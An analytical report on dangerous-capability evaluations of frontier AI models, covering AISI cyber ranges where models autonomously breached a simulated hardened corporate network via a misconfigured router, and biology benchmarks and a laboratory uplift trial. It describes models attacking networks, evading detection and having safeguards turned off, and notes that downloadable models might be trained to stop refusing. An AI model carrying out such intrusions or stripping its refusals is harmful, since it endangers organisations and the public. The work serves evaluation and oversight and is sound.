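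The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections. The network's defences include software that protects individual machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model starts on a computer with network access but no login details for the company's systems. It must recover the hash, or scrambled form, of the password for the research section's main administrator account. AISI gave the models this goal and no further guidance.

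| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted route | 32 steps | None |
| Defences | No active defenders or defensive tools | Automated controls, but no security team |
| Results | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs, later 6 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |
| Tokens per run | Limit of 100 million | Median of 73.1 million used by GPT-6.2 Astra |

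GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Some coverage used the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, as in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run is a poor guide to a typical attempt.

Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The new models are more capable, but the design of the range may also help explain the difference, since a model that can follow a planted chain of flaws has little need for original research.

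### Counting only completed runs

AISI reports that both Astra models solved Zero Energy "in every completed run". The word "completed" matters only for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Leaving out that run applies an inclusion rule to attempts instead of tasks. Counting it would put GPT-6 Astra's success rate between 92% and 100%, so the rule made little difference here.

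Excluding interrupted runs could make a large difference in other tests, because a run that is going badly usually lasts longer and has more time to hit a fault. Suppose a model solves half of its runs, taking 20 hours for each success, and its failures continue to a 100-hour limit. If faults occur at random, once every 100 hours on average, about 82% of the successful runs will finish without a fault, but only 37% of the failures will. The success rate among completed runs will then be 69% instead of 50%. Slower models are also more exposed to faults, and GPT-6 Astra's median run was almost three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Evaluators can deal with this by reporting how many runs they started, and when and why each interrupted run stopped.

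Random variation creates more uncertainty than the missing run does. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed on 12 runs in a row about one time in 20.

Both calculations concern repeated attacks on one network. If AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all networks built to the same standard, a model that could break into only 5% of them would have had a one in 20 chance of succeeding on the one AISI picked. Running the model another hundred times on Zero Energy wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, but testing it on ten different networks would.

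### What changed without a planted route

Success on Zero Energy is better evidence about real networks than success on The Last Ones, because AISI did not plant a weakness in Zero Energy for the models to find. This removes one reason to think the score was too high.

The lack of a planted attack route also made failure harder to interpret. If all three models had failed, AISI could not have told whether they lacked the skill or the network had no usable weakness. The Astra models' success showed that GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though a usable weakness existed. But Thesis9 notes AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

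A range without a planned attack chain also has no ready-made list of steps for measuring partial progress. The jump from no successes for Sol to a perfect record for GPT-6 Astra may therefore exaggerate how much the underlying skills improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found narrower gaps between the two models on small tests of individual skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%.

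Small differences like these can grow over a long attack. If an attack has 30 steps and a model has a 94% chance of completing each one, it will finish about 16% of the time. At 85% per step, it will finish less than 1% of the time. In a real attack, a model can retry a step or find a way around it, so it would succeed more often than these figures suggest. Even so, a moderate gain in reliability can take a model from failing constantly to succeeding regularly.

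AISI also left an opening by accident. Zorz quotes its explanation that a misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. Real companies make such mistakes too, so exploiting one is a real hacking skill. But AISI meant to test whether the models could break in from outside, and it acknowledges that they effectively started with a foothold. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

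The trend from April to December is hard to measure because the range changed along with the models. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much. It has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. Running Mythos Preview on Zero Energy would show how much of the change came from newer models.

### Defences the range lacked

The most important missing defence was a security team. Zero Energy's automated controls could block some actions, but nobody investigated suspicious activity or shut the intruder out. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access for long.

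Other evidence suggests that this gap matters. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%, so the skill that Zero Energy tested least barely improved between the two models. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The company was promoting its own technology, and its figures don't show how the Astra models would have done.

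AISI also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it didn't work well with the virtual machines in the range. Here the rule that a test environment must run reliably removed a defence instead of a task. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both choices probably made the network easier to attack, though AISI would have to repeat the test with the defences in place to measure how much.

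Zero Energy differs from real companies in some ways that could raise or lower the result. It is small and has no cloud services or real users, so an attacker has fewer accounts to steal and nobody to trick, but also less to search through. The result is less informative about most organisations because they now rely on cloud services.

Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access or human help, and AISI thinks better scaffolds or bigger budgets could improve the results, so it describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes what the models can do on Zero Energy, but it doesn't make their 100% success rate a lower bound for other networks.

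AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. OpenAI told reporters that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

### What outsiders make of such results

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, Constantin reports. OpenAI had already placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if, without human help, it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating, particularly on the second condition. A test on a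 single simulated company can't show whether a model meets the first.

Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. It concluded that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The same model succeeded 11 times on Zero Energy, which AISI presents as a hardened network. Both findings could be correct, because the two evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy had strong controls, but it also had a faulty router, a disabled Windows defence and no security team. GPT-6 Astra may therefore be able to break into some well-built networks that nobody is monitoring, but not the best-protected ones.

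Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) goes further, concluding that a leading model can carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits when people take the threat seriously. But its warning that testing a model alone understates the danger fits the earlier evidence on scaffolds. No listed task in OpenAI's hacking test measured the behaviour that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

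## Biology questions, laboratory trials and what they leave out

Many tests of biological risk consist of written questions, because evaluators can't let a model help someone make a dangerous virus the way they can let it attack a copy of a company's network. Ho and Berg (2025), of Epoch AI, reviewed eight companies' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

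These questions usually have to satisfy four rules. Experts must agree on the answer, or nobody can score the question. The answer must not turn up in a web search, because a model that only repeats public web pages adds little danger. The question must fit into text or still images, and it must not reveal hazardous information. These rules leave out problems that experts argue about, work that depends on manual skill, and the most dangerous topics.

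### How virologists built a hard test

SecureBio, a group that works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can help when an experiment fails. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio chose the questions for its virology test. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and the reviewers and writers did not know each other's identities. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio dropped those they could answer. After these checks, 322 questions remained, 221 of them with an image. The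 test also leaves out general methods of molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

For the human baseline, virologists answered questions that SecureBio had matched to the specialities they listed. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. In 2025, the leading models scored far higher than the experts:

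| Test-taker | Score | Share of virologists it beat on their own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 94% |

The scoring method makes the gap look large. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must select every true one and no false ones. If every question had seven statements, and mistakes on different statements were independent, someone who judged 81% of statements correctly would get about 23% of the questions right, and someone who judged 89% correctly would get about 44%. An 8-point difference in judging statements would become a 21-point difference in the score.

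### Does choosing hard questions enlarge the model's lead?

Keeping only questions that people fail tends to lower scores, but it changes a model's lead over people only if it lowers the model's score and theirs by different amounts. Suppose a pool has 100 questions, and non-experts can look up the answers to 40 of them. Experts and the model both get 90% of those 40 right. On the other 60, which the filter keeps, experts score 22% and the model scores 44%. The model's lead is 22 points on those 60 questions, but only about 13 points on the whole pool.

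VCT's web-search rule could plausibly have this effect. Experts with internet access should do well on questions whose answers are online, so removing these questions takes away some of their best chances to match a model.

SecureBio filtered questions on non-experts' answers and used experts who had not seen the questions for the baseline. This avoids the cruder error of keeping the questions that experts got wrong and then reporting those same experts' scores. Bad luck alone would then have made the experts look weak. SecureBio also matched questions to the experts' specialities, so their low scores don't come from being asked about unfamiliar methods.

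The filter is unlikely to have created o3's lead. If the pool held 500 questions, SecureBio dropped 178 of them. Experts would have needed to beat o3 by about 39 points on those 178 to match it on the whole pool. This calculation is rough, because each expert answered only some of the questions, but such a large lead seems implausible on questions that a novice could look up. Many of the other dropped questions were probably faulty and don't belong in the comparison. The size of o3's lead is less certain.

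Whether the web-search rule causes a bias also depends on what the test is for. Dropping questions whose answers anyone can find online makes sense if evaluators want to know what a model adds to the internet. The rule is worse for comparing models with experts on laboratory troubleshooting in general, because some of that work is looking things up.

### Experts working alone

Requiring each question to have an agreed answer may also favour models. SecureBio notes that each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual virologists were surprisingly bad at identifying it. It suggests that leading models do better because their training data contains the views of many experts.

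The difference between one expert and several also appears in results from another test, for which OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote questions meant to be obscure to anyone without experience in the field. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the models tested beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none beat the "consensus" score of 80%, which comes from taking the most common expert answer to each question (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

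Virologists normally ask colleagues for help, according to SecureBio's own account of laboratory life, but those who took VCT for the human baseline were not allowed to. This rule makes sense if the threat is someone working alone. However, it makes the model's lead over the virologists a poor guide to how much a well-staffed laboratory would gain from the model.

### Scores in 2026

The text-or-images rule excludes more questions when a model can't interpret images. VCT's July 2026 version has 279 questions, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 that need an image. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining 107, close to their score on the original test, so the text questions seem about as hard for them as the original mix. But reading a photograph of cells is a separate skill for a model. A model that scored 50% on those 107 could score anywhere from 19%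 to 81% on all 279, depending on how it did on the image questions. A user might get around a model's inability to interpret images by describing the photograph.

Models that anyone can download now match or beat experts on these tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that its model performed roughly as well as experts on VCT and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a related test of practical knowledge. Reflection AI's Beam, released in November 2026, scored 61% on the pathogen test, compared with a human reference score of 31%.

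Beam also scored 48.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers the general methods that VCT leaves out. The highest score in Reflection AI's comparison was 59.3%, from Kimi K3. A score of 33% beats the median expert on questions in the expert's own field. The models' lead over experts therefore extends beyond the specialised topics SecureBio chose for VCT.

On these tests, Reflection AI marks any answer that doesn't match the key as wrong and doesn't count refusals separately. A model that knows an answer but refuses to give it will look less capable than it is. This matters for a downloadable model, because users may be able to train it to stop refusing.

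### Hazardous questions and missing tools

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. They cover knowledge related to weapons, with sensitive information removed before publication. Removing it was reasonable, but it means the public score can't measure what a model knows about the most dangerous details.

The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Hazardous details may be rarer in training data than the material in public questions, and a developer may also have removed them deliberately. In either case, the public questions would overstate the model's dangerous knowledge. But WMDP was designed partly to help developers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. A developer who used its questions to choose what to remove could lower the score while leaving related knowledge in place, and the benchmark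 would understate the danger. Private tests can include more sensitive questions, but outsiders can't check them.

Ho and Berg found that WMDP questions often resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work. They consider VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench, a broad test of biology research skills from the non-profit research lab FutureHouse. By mid-2025, models had largely saturated WMDP and the parts of LAB-Bench that companies commonly used.

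The questions in ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, use published laboratory instructions with an error added or a step removed. The model must choose the correction that would fix the experiment. This gives each question a clear answer, but Ho and Berg doubt that the artificial errors resemble real ones. They also point out that an attacker could read the correct published version.

Models at first did much worse than PhD-level researchers on the same LAB-Bench questions, but part of that gap may have come from unequal access to tools. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the human participants could use tools, while the models could not.

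Planned Obsolescence also argues that a model is probably safe if it fails these tests, but not necessarily dangerous if it passes. The first claim is too strong for a test that selects hard questions. A model could fail most of VCT and still help a novice with simpler problems, or find in minutes what the novice would need days to find. Low scores are more reassuring on easy tests, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting test results.

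### A trial in a real laboratory

Knowing how to fix an experiment is useful only to someone who can carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

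Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

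The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues used unrelated, low-risk materials for the different tasks, so completing them all would not produce a dangerous virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so.

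| Task | AI group | Internet group | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

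None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells is close ($P = 0.059$). The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average.

When Hong and colleagues included only the 128 people who met their attendance rule, the success rates for growing cells were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference ($P = 0.025$). But dropping absentees can introduce selection bias even in a randomised trial, because people who are struggling may stop coming, and AI access could affect who struggles. The main analysis avoids this bias by keeping everyone in their assigned group and counting people who left early as not completing the tasks.

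The AI group also did better on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. The 22 comparisons aren't independent, because anyone who reached a late step had also completed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than the count suggests. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose an analysis that combined the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

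### What the null result leaves open

With only nine completions, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The internet group's actual rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that rise would need more than 300 people in each group.

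The choice of tasks is a separate problem, because it probably made both groups' success rates too high. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the work, especially the DNA assembly. An attacker would also have to obtain equipment and materials, and then combine the steps into one project.

The effect on the *difference* between the groups is harder to predict. If AI is especially useful for planning a project and choosing equipment, leaving out that work understates AI's benefit. If the main obstacles are money, access and physical skill, including them could reduce the difference.

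Other conditions probably held both groups back. Participants could work on the tasks only during sessions and couldn't ask other people for help, even on internet forums. A determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, as Ho and Berg note, and might be more motivated than a paid participant. More time could reveal a benefit among people who had made progress but not finished.

The AI group may not have used the models well. About 40% of its members never uploaded an image, although laboratory problems are often visual. But people who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

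The models also gave some bad advice. Their step-by-step instructions for growing cells were useful, but for assembling DNA they frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. A newer model that made fewer of these mistakes might help more. GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's seventh week, according to the dates Hong and colleagues give, and most of the work relied on models that are now more than a year old. The researchers caution against using the result to estimate the worst risk from leading models.

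Planned Obsolescence had earlier proposed a more demanding trial. Each novice would receive $50,000 and three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, buying their own equipment and choosing their own methods. Half would use AI. This trial would include much of the work that Hong and colleagues left out, but it would cost far more. It would also need a very large number of participants if few people finished.

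### Why screen-based tests show a larger benefit

Zhang and colleagues also tested novices with and without AI, but on questions and computer-based problems. They used eight sets of tasks, including VCT and parts of LAB-Bench, and models from roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

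Newer models can't be the main reason for the contrast with the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42. Screen-based tasks need no physical skill and present problems that experts have already described in precise technical language. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's advice makes sense.

The choice of questions could also inflate the ratio. SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which makes VCT especially hard for Zhang and colleagues' internet-only group. Suppose that group scores 5% on 60 hard questions and the AI group scores 20%, four times as much. Suppose also that the evaluators dropped 40 easier questions, on which the groups would have scored 80% and 90%. On all 100 questions, the groups would have scored 35% and 48%, a ratio of only 1.4.

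That example shows only how large the effect could be. The eight sets followed different rules, and a benefit on questions that the internet can't easily answer is still a real benefit. The sample was also small, with ten people doing the written tests and another 47 doing the coding and computer-based tasks. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their ratios aren't directly comparable.

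Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. A score such as o3's 43.8% on VCT may therefore overstate how much the model would help a novice, even before any laboratory work begins.

A person with laboratory training could gain more, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad advice. Question-based tests are probably more informative about someone with practical skills who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge. The laboratory trial is more informative about beginners, but it was short and used older models. A trial that gave newer models to both beginners and trained biologists could test this explanation directly.

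### What companies should disclose

Companies' private tests are harder to assess. Ho and Berg found that companies often omitted details that seemed safe to publish, such as the range of possible scores, how they tried to get the best performance from a model, and who ran the tests. For example, Anthropic set the threshold for a test of planning to acquire biological weapons at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. That makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not state the maximum.

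Coverage also varied between companies. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no information about whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any such tests. They concluded that the published tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was right to take precautions because it could not rule this out.

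In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a set of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They had consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat, how the test was built and scored, how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the human baseline, and the conclusions. A report gets full, half or no credit on each criterion.

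To help readers detect selection bias, companies that use only part of a test should give its original length and explain how they chose the questions. Reflection AI does this for VCT, reporting that it excluded 172 of 279 questions because they needed images. Companies should also explain how they handled questions with ambiguous answers. For human baselines, they should report how they recruited participants, how much time and which resources participants had, and how the participants' test differed from the model's.

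Under STREAM, a company can also withhold hazardous details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Readers would still have to trust that body, but they wouldn't have to rely on the company alone.

The standard grades only the report, so a company could earn full credit for clearly describing a poor test. It also doesn't require companies to say how many candidate questions the test's writers rejected, or why, although one of its example answers mentions five exclusions. Reporting those counts, along with model and human scores on a sample of the usable rejected questions, would show how much the filters had changed the comparison. If the rejected questions are hazardous, the independent reviewer could run them and publish only the scores.
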